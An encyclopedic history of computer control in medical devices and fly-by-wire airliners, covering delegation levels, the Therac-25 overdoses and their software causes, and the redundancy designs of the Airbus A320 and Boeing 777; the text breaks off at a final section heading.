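# Computers in charge of medical treatment and airliner flight: deployment and safety since the 1990s

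## What computers were given to decide, and why size and cost mattered

Software now sets the dose of a radiotherapy beam, the pressure of a ventilator's breaths and the angle of an airliner's elevators. Doctors, nurses and pilots once made such adjustments themselves, but from the 1980s onwards manufacturers assigned a growing share of them to processors small enough to fit inside the machine. Engineers call such equipment safety-critical because its failure can injure or kill people. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight controls, ventilators and radiation therapy machines as examples. Most of the software is conventional, meaning that a programmer wrote out what it does. A smaller and newer part is machine learning, in which developers shape a program's behaviour by fitting it to data. Both kinds raise the questions of what evidence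 can show that a system is safe and who is responsible when it causes harm.

### Four degrees of delegation

Computers can have different degrees of control over a decision. A computer may advise, act once a person approves, act unless a person objects, or act repeatedly without anyone approving each action.

Decision support software only recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it. Goulden (1993), in *Wait while I ask my notebook*, an article in the British newspaper *The Independent*, described one such program, the Epileptologist Assistant, from a veterans' hospital in Dallas. It prompted a nurse to ask an epileptic patient 30 to 50 questions, then printed a report with suggested changes of treatment, which the doctor could alter or adopt. The cockpit equivalent is the flight director, which computes and displays the pitch and roll needed to hold a course, while the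 pilot flies by hand. In practice, people can rely heavily on such advice. In 1973 a Delta Air Lines DC-9 struck a sea wall short of the runway at Boston in very poor visibility. Its crew had probably followed a flight director set to the wrong mode without checking it against the raw landing signals.

Some computers choose an action but need a person's approval to carry it out. The Airbus A320 is a fly-by-wire airliner, which means that its pilots' movements go to computers as electrical signals and the computers move the control surfaces. It will not leave cruising altitude on a programmed descent until a pilot enables the descent. A semi-automatic defibrillator, the kind that hangs on the wall in railway stations, reads the patient's heart rhythm through two pads and decides whether a shock would help. If so, it charges itself and waits for the rescuer to press a button. The rescuer usually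 cannot read a heart trace, so pressing the button in effect confirms only that nobody is touching the patient.

When a person has a veto, the computer acts unless that person stops it. A wearable defibrillator sounds an alarm before it delivers a shock, and a patient who is still conscious can hold down two buttons to prevent it. This makes sense because a patient who needs the shock has generally fainted. An airliner's flight management system, the computer into which pilots load a route, flies that route turn by turn unless a pilot intervenes.

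In a closed loop, software measures, decides and acts repeatedly without a person approving each action. Yaw dampers on jet airliners have done this since the 1950s, sensing when the nose swings sideways and moving the rudder against the swing. A ventilator can do the same for a patient, measuring the patient's oxygen or carbon dioxide and changing its own settings in response. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) describes how designers first pursued good gas exchange and later turned to preventing the injury that ventilators can do to lungs.

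How much is delegated to computers varies by function, even within one machine. The A320's computers do not start a descent without permission, but its envelope protection, software that blocks commands that would take the aircraft beyond set limits, runs all the time. Closed loops also differ in how easily a person can intervene. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, a 1990 airliner, a pilot could override the stall protection by pulling harder on the controls, whereas on the A320 a pilot had to switch off some of the flight control computers.

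McDaniel used a finer scale of ten levels in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, written at a US Air Force laboratory, and argued that the higher levels suit functions that are highly reliable and of low criticality. Designers have often ignored the second condition. Stabilising an aircraft and restarting a heart are among the most critical functions, yet both were given to closed-loop control early, mainly because people are too slow or, in the patient's case, unconscious. Stengel made a similar engineering argument in *Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, a conference paper of September 1992. A pilot senses, corrects errors and decides what to do next. Sensing and correcting are fast tasks that leave little time for thought, so he wanted machines to take them over and give pilots time to deal with the unexpected.

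### What counted as AI around 1990

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) defines artificial intelligence as the design of systems that show characteristics associated with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and reasoning. Around 1990, the commercial product that best fitted this description was the expert system, a program that reaches decisions by applying rules based on specialists' knowledge. Many expert systems were modeled on MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built between 1972 and 1980 to help physicians diagnose blood infections. It also recommended antibiotics, according to *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*. Its rules had the form "if these findings hold, then draw this conclusion", and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, chose which rules to apply and in what order. Other developers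 could therefore remove the medical rules and add their own to the remaining program, called a "shell".

Rules of this sort went out of date easily. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, called expert systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. Goulden's article describes how Steven Hand, who was working on an expert system for Hodgkin's disease, found that he could not produce one version for every hospital, because treatment varied from place to place, drug regimes changed regularly, and new techniques made the program's suggestions outdated.

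The other approach was the neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections adjust as it processes examples. Interest collapsed after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer network could sort cases only if a straight boundary separated them, and recovered only in the 1980s. Goulden reported that by 1993 finance houses were training networks on the application forms of known bad customers and then of good ones, until the networks could sort new applicants. The medical systems he described were all rule-based.

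A fly-by-wire computer takes the position of the pilot's stick and the readings of the aircraft's sensors, solves equations that engineers derived from the physics of flight, and sends the result to the control surfaces. The controller of a radiotherapy machine such as the Therac-25 likewise carried out a programmer's instructions for setting up and switching a beam. Neither system learned or contained a specialist's rules of thumb, so hardly anybody called them AI. Stengel kept the word "intelligent" for more ambitious systems that would learn about the aircraft and its mission, although he used it loosely enough to include the Apollo spacecraft's guidance as an early example. He also warned that learning is not always desirable in flight control, because a system that adapts too quickly may respond to a passing disturbance as if the aircraft itself had changed.

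The software called AI usually had the least authority. Medical expert systems gave advice, and in aviation, *Identification of artificial Intelligence (AI) applications* (Adkisson, 1994), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), looked for uses in maintaining and monitoring ground facilities. Meanwhile, ordinary control software was moving rudders and switching radiation beams. Stengel asked which decisions a machine may take without human supervision, and whether it must outperform the person it replaces before anyone adopts it. Both questions apply equally to ordinary control software.

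These terms have since blurred, so a system's label is a poor guide to how much it decides. *SOLVe*, a ventilator controller from 2023, is an expert system running in a closed loop, and the 2025 review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* counts fully automated closed-loop devices among "AI-guided systems". In aviation, by contrast, *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* treats the machine learning introduced so far as "just more automation", because the pilot or controller remains in command.

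### From the minicomputer to the chip

Before this software could run inside a treatment machine or an aircraft, the computer had to be small enough to fit. Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-8, the first minicomputer to sell in large numbers, cost about $18,000 in 1965 and was roughly the size of a small refrigerator. In 1971 Intel began selling a microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, and by 1975 a buyer could get one, the MOS Technology 6502, for $25. The two prices are not directly comparable, because a chip also needs memory, a power supply and circuits to connect it to sensors, but the processor was no longer the expensive part.

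A minicomputer could control a room-sized machine such as the Therac-25, which delivered radiation therapy, but it was too large to fit inside a bedside ventilator or an implant. Manufacturers began putting microprocessors into ventilators in the early 1980s. The microprocessor read pressure and flow during each breath and adjusted the valves accordingly. Making the ventilator adjust treatment automatically to the patient's response then required an extra sensor and more software, but no second cabinet. For implants such as pacemakers, power consumption mattered as much as size, because the device has to run for years on a sealed battery.

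Aircraft computers also became smaller and cheaper. In 1972 NASA flew an F-8 fighter under digital fly-by-wire control with no mechanical backup, using guidance hardware from the Apollo moon programme. The Apollo computer alone weighed about 32 kilograms. Two decades later, each primary flight computer of the Boeing 777 contained three different microprocessors, one of them an Intel 80486, the chip then found in office PCs. An aircraft that depends entirely on its flight control computers becomes uncontrollable if all of them stop, so designers install three or four in parallel, have them compare results, and exclude any that disagrees with the rest. Small, cheap processors made this design practical, whereas its weight and cost would have been hard to justify with the hardware of 1965.

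Expert systems also became cheaper. In the 1980s firms had sold them on LISP machines, very expensive computers built for AI programming, until general-purpose workstations replaced those machines. The National Research Council counts 56 expert-system shells on sale by 1992, 40 of which ran on Macintosh or IBM-compatible personal computers. Goulden wrote his article around this time, when Apple and other manufacturers were about to launch handheld "personal digital assistants". He imagined one prompting a police constable who was taking notes, but thought it more likely that the constable would still be using a notebook and pen.

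Cheap hardware is a reason to automate, but not always a good one. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists three sources of pressure for automation: the availability of the technology, safety and efficiency, and support for the controller. The FAA's design standard *Automation* (2003) instructs designers not to automate simply because they can. Cheap processors also did not guarantee adoption. *A Comparative Data-Based Modeling Study on Respiratory CO2 Gas Exchange* reports that by 2016 closed-loop ventilators had still not spread as widely as people had expected. The price of a chip was probably not the obstacle by then.

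### Safety, reliability and accountability

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Safety concerns harm, and the National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. They count a system as safe when that risk falls below a level society tolerates. No system has zero risk, and the tolerable level depends on the setting. People accept more risk from a military aircraft than from an airliner, for example. A patient may also reasonably accept a dangerous treatment because the disease is worse, whereas an airline passenger boards in good health.

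A system can be safe without being reliable, or reliable without being safe. A radiotherapy machine that repeatedly fails to switch on is unreliable, but that fault by itself will not burn anyone. A flight director that faultlessly computes commands for the wrong mode is reliable, but it can lead a crew into a sea wall. Reliability matters more where switching off is itself dangerous. Engineers can fit a radiation beam with an interlock, a check that prevents the machine from operating in a dangerous configuration, and let it stop treatment whenever something looks wrong. A ventilator or a fly-by-wire airliner cannot safely stop in this way, because the patient must keep breathing and the aircraft must keep flying.

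A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a high-powered beam with its filter out of place or an aircraft close to stalling. Safety engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is tolerable. Assurance is the evidence and argument that the risk is tolerable. Many industries set this out in a document called a safety case, which is valid only for the operating conditions it covers. Commercial jets have an excellent safety record. At the 2022 fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. That figure comes from aircraft already in service, and a new control system has no such record.

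Accountability begins when assurance has failed. A NASA memorandum on highly automated flight defines it as "the obligation to answer for an action taken", which in practice means that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain the harm and bear the consequences. American aviation rules place this duty on the pilot in command, however much automation is running. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett explains that a pilot can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for the outcome. Envelope protection complicates this rule, because if software can refuse a pilot's command, its designers hold part of the final authority while the pilot still answers for the flight.

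### Two fields with different institutions

Aviation regulators approve aircraft designs. A manufacturer must show that a new model meets the airworthiness rules before the FAA or its European counterpart grants a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to that design. If a defect emerges later, the regulator can order every operator to correct it. Pilots need a rating for the particular approved model they fly. After a crash, an investigating body such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) establishes the cause and publishes a report to help prevent further accidents. American law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so the courts decide who is to blame.

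Medicine splits these jobs among several institutions. In the United States, state boards license doctors, generally to practice all of medicine rather than to use particular devices. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices under a 1976 law, but largely leaves doctors to decide how to use them on a given patient. Hospitals mostly review deaths in confidence, and lawsuits may end in settlements with private terms. Harm is also harder to notice than in a plane crash, which kills many people in one place, because a faulty treatment machine injures patients one at a time, in different hospitals, and those patients are already ill. When the Therac-25 gave its first known overdose in 1985, medicine had no equivalent of the NTSB to connect that case with the ones that followed.

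## The Therac-25 overdoses and the investigation of 1993

No public body held an official inquiry into the Therac-25 accidents. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, and Clark Turner, a lawyer studying for a doctorate in computer science. They drew on lawsuits, depositions and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They could not get detailed information on how the manufacturer had developed the software, so they inferred most of it from letters and testimony. Their account of the faults is firmer because it relies on descriptions that the manufacturer gave to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

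### From hardware interlocks to software checks

A medical linear accelerator produces a beam of high-energy electrons. Doctors treat shallow tumours with the electrons directly and deeper ones with X-rays, which the machine produces by placing a target in the beam. In the 1970s Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, and the French firm CGR built two such machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a minicomputer to existing CGR accelerators. The computer made the machines more convenient, but they could work without it and kept their hardware interlocks.

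AECL designed the Therac-25 around computer control from the start and began selling it in late 1982. A turntable moved different equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. Electron treatment used scanning magnets to spread the electrons, and X-ray treatment used a target and a flattening filter. A third position, the "field light", held a mirror and a lamp for aligning the patient, when no beam was expected. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed roughly 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. The basic hazard was therefore that the beam could run at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

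The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against this. AECL chose not to duplicate them all on the Therac-25 and left much of the checking to software. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to the 1993 paper, one programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code. He left AECL in 1986, and none of the employees lawyers later questioned could describe his education or experience.

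### Six overdoses

Eleven Therac-25s went into service, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed. These patients received their doses over small areas, so their injuries depended on which tissue the beam hit.

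| Place and date | Estimated dose, in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Patient lost a breast and the use of her arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; patient died of her cancer in November |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but much lower than in the 1987 accident there | Chronic ulcer, skin grafts, minor disability |
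| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; patient died of complications five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Brain injury; patient died three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000, instead of 86 | Patient, already terminally ill, died of related complications in April |

The doses are reconstructions, and clinics that simulated the faults got widely different results. The death toll is clearer, with Leveson and Turner linking three deaths to the overdoses, the last that of a man with terminal cancer. Later accounts often overstate the number. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), for example, gives "at least six confirmed deaths", which the 1993 record does not support.

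Operators had little chance of recognising an overdose from the console. Some error messages consisted of the word "Malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a serious fault, the software suspended treatment and required a full reset. After a supposedly minor one, it only paused treatment, and the operator could resume by pressing the P key, up to five times. Such stops were routine, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

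At Tyler in March 1986, the operator saw "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. A sheet on the machine listed the code only as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, because the intense beam had saturated the ion chambers that measured it. She pressed P to resume treatment, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. In training she had been told of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, lists the machine's failure to shut down permanently at this point among the causes, along with the software bugs, the obscure message and the poor interface.

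### The Tyler fault: an edit within eight seconds

After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. With practice, he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The fault depended on typing speed, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to edit quickly.

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks concurrently, and they communicated through shared variables in memory. One two-byte variable held the treatment mode and energy. A task called Hand used one byte to position the turntable, while a data-entry routine, Datent, used the other to set the beam. The accident required the two bytes to take effect at different times:

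1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and pressed the return key until the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software then marked data entry as complete.
2. Datent loaded the beam settings for X-rays and called a routine named Magnet to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Magnet called a delay routine, Ptime, several times during this wait. Ptime checked for edits only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. The software therefore ignored any edit made during the later runs.
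4. Within the eight seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the command line. The screen now showed the correct mode, and Hand moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. When Magnet finished, Datent checked only whether data entry was complete. The cursor had already reached the command line once, so the answer was yes, and the program moved on with the X-ray beam settings still in place.
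6. The operator pressed B for "beam on", and the patient received a narrow electron beam at X-ray strength.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of several concurrent tasks finishes first. The software appears not to have compared the turntable position with the beam settings. AECL's repair kept the flag set until all the magnets were ready and added a variable to record whether the cursor was still away from the command line.

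The screen's design had made such quick edits more likely. Operators had complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so before the first installation AECL let them copy existing values by pressing return. The Tyler operator had also become faster with experience, which made triggering the fault more likely.

### The Yakima fault: a counter that returned to zero

The 1987 accident at Yakima involved different code. The operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then used a "set" command that should have returned it to the treatment position.

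During setup, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 each time. A second task checked the turntable's position and recorded a fault if it was wrong, but skipped this check if Class3 was zero.

Class3 occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to 0, so the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran each time, the software skipped the check for about a tenth of a second every 26 seconds. At Yakima the operator gave the "set" command during one of these intervals, and the software turned on the full 25-million-electron-volt beam with the mirror in its path and neither the target nor the scanning magnets in place.

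AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed non-zero value on each pass instead of adding to it. FDA official Ed Miller thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose. Leveson and Turner also consider a software error likely in that case, but they found no way to establish which software errors, if any, caused the first three accidents.

### Numbers without evidence

In March 1983, more than two years before the first known overdose, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and analysts multiply their probabilities if the events are independent. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and analysts can approximate the combined probability by adding the individual ones if they are small.

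AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any that remained out of the analysis. It attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances, such as alpha particles striking a chip. Yet the fault tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10<sup>-11</sup> and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. The report gave no justification for either number. At best, they were estimates of how often hardware trouble would disrupt a flawless program. The wrong-energy box fed an OR gate, so it added almost nothing to the total at 10<sup>-11</sup> but could have dominated it with a realistic figure for programming errors.

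After the Hamilton overdose, AECL suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position. It modified the switch system and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, although it told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson guesses in *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her book on system safety, that AECL reached this figure by multiplying in the typical failure probability of such a switch, about 10<sup>-5</sup>. That would be valid only if the failures were independent and software played no part. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, hospital staff ruled out the accelerator, partly because of AECL's figure, and X-rayed her heating pad, which they suspected of causing the burn.

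AECL also relied on the software's record of use. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then conceded under questioning that he meant "2,700 hours of use". In planned tests, engineers try unusual inputs and compare the results with what should have happened, whereas ordinary use mostly repeats common sequences. The Tyler fault needed a particular mistake followed by a fast correction, and the clinic there had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. Both faults had been in the code all along, as *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) points out, and only rare conditions triggered them. Hours without an accident are also hard to count when the dose monitor can display an overdose as an underdose. Statistical limits aside, the 2,700 hours showed mainly that the software usually worked.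 *Medical Devices* describes the software as highly reliable and argues that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

### The same bug behind an interlock

The Therac-20 contained the bug behind the Tyler accidents, but the bug injured nobody on that machine. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that whenever a new class of students started using the centre's Therac-20, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The students made many mistakes and edited the screen in unusual ways. After hearing about Tyler, Borger found that certain editing sequences triggered the same software error. Independent circuits on the Therac-20 then kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance to the clinic.

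Researchers have since reproduced the contrast using formal models, simplified versions of the machines in which a program can check every sequence of actions. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) found the modelled Therac-20 strictly more robust to operator behaviour than the modelled Therac-25. In that model, the dangerous edit is from electrons to X-rays, the reverse of the edit made at Tyler. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) also found the Therac-25 vulnerable when an operator reselects the mode, but not when the operator presses "enter" repeatedly.

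The 2023 study also found that a software check blocking the "beam on" key until the filter was in place would make the Therac-25 as robust as its predecessor. This finding applies to a design in which the check always works. The Therac-25 already had a software check on turntable position, and a counting error disabled it at Yakima.

### Denials, recall and repair

Soon after the first accident, the physicist at Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. In February 1986 AECL told Yakima that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the December burn, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. After the March accident at Tyler, according to Hager, AECL staff told him they knew of no overdoses by the machine. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton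 accident, and the Marietta patient had been suing the company for four months. AECL suggested that Tyler look for an electrical fault. An outside engineering firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7, four days before the second overdose.

Regulation did little to connect the overdoses. The FDA had cleared the Therac-25 through pre-market notification, which required a manufacturer to show only that a device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries, but hospitals did not have to until the law changed in 1990.

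After the Hamilton accident, Gordon Symonds of Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau criticised both the hardware and the software. In November 1985 the bureau asked AECL to make the machine end treatment after a dose-rate malfunction and to fit an independent interlock on the turntable. AECL cut the number of times an operator could resume treatment from five to three but did not fit the interlock. The interlock should have kept the beam off at Yakima in 1987, whatever value the counter held.

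On May 2, 1986, after the second Tyler accident, the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan and a new letter to users. AECL's earlier letter had told users to remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open, without explaining why. AECL's first version of the corrective action plan contained six items. When the FDA asked for the software test plan, AECL answered that no single test plan existed. The FDA and AECL were still exchanging revisions when the January 1987 overdose occurred.

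AECL's quality assurance manager said the planned changes would have prevented that accident, but nobody had installed them yet. In February the FDA judged the plan insufficient, required a hardware interlock on the turntable, and told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment. Canada took similar action. A month later hospitals, regulators and AECL met and agreed on priorities in a single day.

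The fifth and final revision, in July 1987, made every dose-related fault suspend treatment, replaced the cryptic messages, and corrected both known bugs. It also added independent monitoring of the turntable and a hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse. A consultant who inspected the code could not establish high confidence in the software for beam scanning and energy selection, so AECL added interlocks that worked without the computer. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain that all the dangerous software problems were gone, but was confident that the added safeguards would prevent catastrophic consequences.

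### The case against a single cause

Most accounts before 1993 blamed a software error. Leveson and Turner considered this misleading, because it implies that the only remedies are perfect software, which is impossible, or no software at all. They also thought "human error" was a useless explanation, since almost any failure can be traced to something a person did or failed to do. They identified four groups of contributing factors: management that did not follow up on reports, overconfidence in software combined with the removal of hardware interlocks, poor software engineering, and unrealistic risk assessments.

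The accidents support this reading. AECL treated the Hamilton overdose as a switch failure, and the overdoses continued. Engineers found one bug after the Tyler accidents, but a different one injured the next patient. The Therac-20 shows that the same coding error can be harmless in another machine. The evidence on software engineering is thinner, as Leveson and Turner acknowledge by writing of "presumably" unacceptable practices. Their approach helps prevent accidents but does not determine how to divide the blame. The courts did not decide that either. The Marietta and 1987 Yakima lawsuits ended in settlements, and another was settled before lawyers could question the programmer.

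Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reviewed the same factors thirty years later and found limited progress. Computers now had enough memory to record what a machine did, unlike the Therac-25's, but engineers struggled to find the warning signs in so much data. Some newer safety-critical systems she had reviewed let operators turn off alarms and then did not show that the alarms were off. She thought the FDA had responded impressively once it understood the accidents, but that its later regulation of medical software was weak.

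She also stressed that the Therac-25 was unusual because its software errors were mistakes in implementation. Nearly all software-related accidents, she argued, come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its specification demands but the specification is wrong. Most standards concentrate on whether programmers have implemented the requirements correctly, so they are better suited to catching errors like those in the Therac-25 than the more common kind.

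Leveson most sharply criticised the use of calculated risks. She wrote that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used a probability to argue that the accident could not happen. A sample made up of accidents, however, cannot show how often such calculations were right. As an alternative she cited the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy had lost no submarine in the programme in 54 years, after losing one every three years on average before it began. This comparison cannot separate the effect of excluding probabilities from that of the programme's other measures.

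Replacing hardware backups with software had made the Therac-25 dangerous, and in 2017 designers were still commonly doing it in medical devices, nuclear power plants, weapons and aircraft.

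## Fly-by-wire airliners: the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777, 1988–1995

Regulators certified the Airbus A320 in early 1988, less than a year after AECL's final revision of the Therac-25. In both machines, software took over work that mechanical parts had done. Airbus, however, assumed that its computers would sometimes fail and designed the aircraft to keep flying when they did.

Earlier Airbus models carried the pilot's movements to the hydraulic actuators through rods, cables and pulleys. Concorde had used electrical signals, but its analogue system moved each surface in proportion to the stick. On the A320, digital computers calculate how far the surfaces should move. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes the system from the manufacturer's side, since all three writers worked for Aerospatiale,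 Airbus's French partner.

### From the stick to the control surface

An A320 pilot flies with a sidestick, a small joystick beside the seat. Pulling it back commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which people on board feel as g. Level flight is 1 g, and pulling up takes more. Moving the stick sideways commands a roll rate. The computers continuously compare the command with the motion that the sensors measure and move the control surfaces to reduce the difference.

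Suppose the pilot pulls the stick back far enough to request 1.3 g. The elevators must move much farther to produce this at low speed than at high speed, so the computers set the elevator angle to suit the speed. When the pilot releases the stick, the request returns to 1 g and the aircraft holds its path, even in a gust. Briere and colleagues compare the software to the inner loop of an autopilot, with the pilot acting as the outer loop and setting the objectives.

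The same software enforces the limits of the flight envelope. It keeps the load factor between −1 and +2.5 g, the nose between 15 degrees below the horizon and 30 degrees above it, and the bank angle within about 65 degrees. It also intervenes when the aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed by about 6 knots. The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Beyond a critical angle, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. If the pilot holds the stick fully back, the aircraft goes only to the highest angle the software permits. A related function, alpha floor, automatically applies full thrust when the angle of attack gets too high.

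### Normal, alternate and direct law

A control law is the rule that converts stick movement into movement of the control surfaces. Normal law, which includes all the protections, needs flight data from at least two independent sources that agree. The aircraft carries three units that measure airspeed, altitude and motion, so if one fails, the computers can still check the other two against each other. After further failures, the computers may be unable to identify the correct reading, and they switch to a simpler law.

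Alternate law keeps the load-factor limits but removes some or all of the other protections, so a pilot may be able to stall the aircraft. The A330, a larger Airbus with the same basic design, switches to alternate law after events such as faults in two of the three sensor units or the loss of both engines. Direct law moves the control surfaces in proportion to the stick and has no protections. The A330 switches to it if all three inertial units or the primary flight computers fail. The crew can therefore lose the protections when instruments are failing and they are already busy.

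If the electrical controls fail completely, the A320's pilots still have a mechanical link to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser. Traverse (2003) explains that this link should keep the aircraft flying safely while the crew resets the computers or restores electrical power. Airbus claimed no credit for the link in certification, so it had to show that the electrical system was safe enough without it.

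### Five computers in two designs

A flight control computer can fail by stopping or by sending wrong commands. Wrong commands are more immediately dangerous, because one computer could move an elevator to its limit before the crew reacted. If a computer stops, another can take over, unless the same fault stops them all.

To catch wrong commands, Airbus divided each of the A320's five computers into two channels with separate processors, memory, power supplies and software. The command channel controls the surfaces, and the monitoring channel makes its own calculation. If the results differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, relays cut the computer's outputs and the computer next in priority takes over. Engineers had to set the threshold loose enough that small sensor differences would not disconnect healthy computers, but tight enough to stop a real error from reaching the control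 surfaces.

Airbus used two designs from different teams for the A320's flight-control computers so that one fault would not stop them all. Thomson-CSF built the two elevator and aileron computers around the Motorola 68010 microprocessor. SFENA and Aerospatiale built the three spoiler and elevator computers around the Intel 80186. Each design had two channels with separate software, so Airbus needed four software packages, although one would have performed the same functions. Crews can fly the aircraft safely on a single working computer. Airbus also placed the computers in three locations and ran their wiring along separate routes so that damage in one part of the aircraft would not disable them all.

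Briere and colleagues write that Airbus did not develop any of the software less carefully on account of this variety. Their account of the safety evidence is also more cautious than AECL's fault tree, because Airbus calculated probabilities for hardware failures but assessed design faults, including programming errors, only qualitatively. Before flight tests began, test pilots flew provisional control laws in a simulator from 1984, and engineers tested the real computers in three more simulators from 1986. One of those three could be connected to the "iron bird", a full-scale replica of the hydraulic and electrical systems.

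Separately written programs offer little protection against a mistaken requirement. Most of the A320's flight control software specification was a copy of the aircraft manufacturer's functional specification. Copying avoided errors in translation, but programmers would also implement any mistake in the original.

### The Boeing 777's three computers

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995. According to *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), written by a Boeing employee, the company wanted the aircraft to handle as pilots' training and experience had taught them to expect, so it kept the control column, wheel and pedals. The captain's controls are mechanically linked to the first officer's. When the autopilot is flying, motors move both sets so that the pilots can see what it is doing.

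Pushing or pulling the 777's control column requests a blend of pitch rate, which matters most at low speed, and load factor, which matters most at high speed. Boeing also kept the tendency of older aircraft to raise the nose and slow down when the speed drifts above the value the pilot has set, and to lower the nose when the speed drops below it.

Three primary flight computers calculate the commands, and each contains three processing lanes that perform the same calculations. Bartley calls the lanes identical, but FlightGlobal reports that their microprocessors and power supplies differ. Using different processors protects against a flaw in one chip, but not against an error in the control laws that all nine lanes compute.

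Each A320 flight-control computer has two sides that must agree. A disagreement shows an error but not which side is wrong, so the whole computer has to drop out. The 777 uses voting. Each of its three computers has three lanes that compare results, and two lanes can shut out a faulty third so that the computer can continue. The three computers then compare commands, and each selects the middle value. If they calculate elevator angles of 4.0, 4.1 and 9.0 degrees, for example, all three send 4.1. An airline may fly a 777 for up to ten days with two failed lanes, provided they are in different computers.

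Four mainly analogue units, the actuator control electronics, turn the commands into movement. Like the Airbus, the 777 has simpler modes to fall back on. A total loss of airspeed data, for instance, puts the aircraft into secondary mode, which removes the envelope protection. In direct mode, the analogue units bypass the flight computers and follow the pilot's controls. The aircraft enters direct mode automatically if all three computers fail, and pilots can select it with a switch. Cables still connect the wheel to two spoiler panels and provide a backup for trimming the stabiliser.

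### Hard limits or heavy controls

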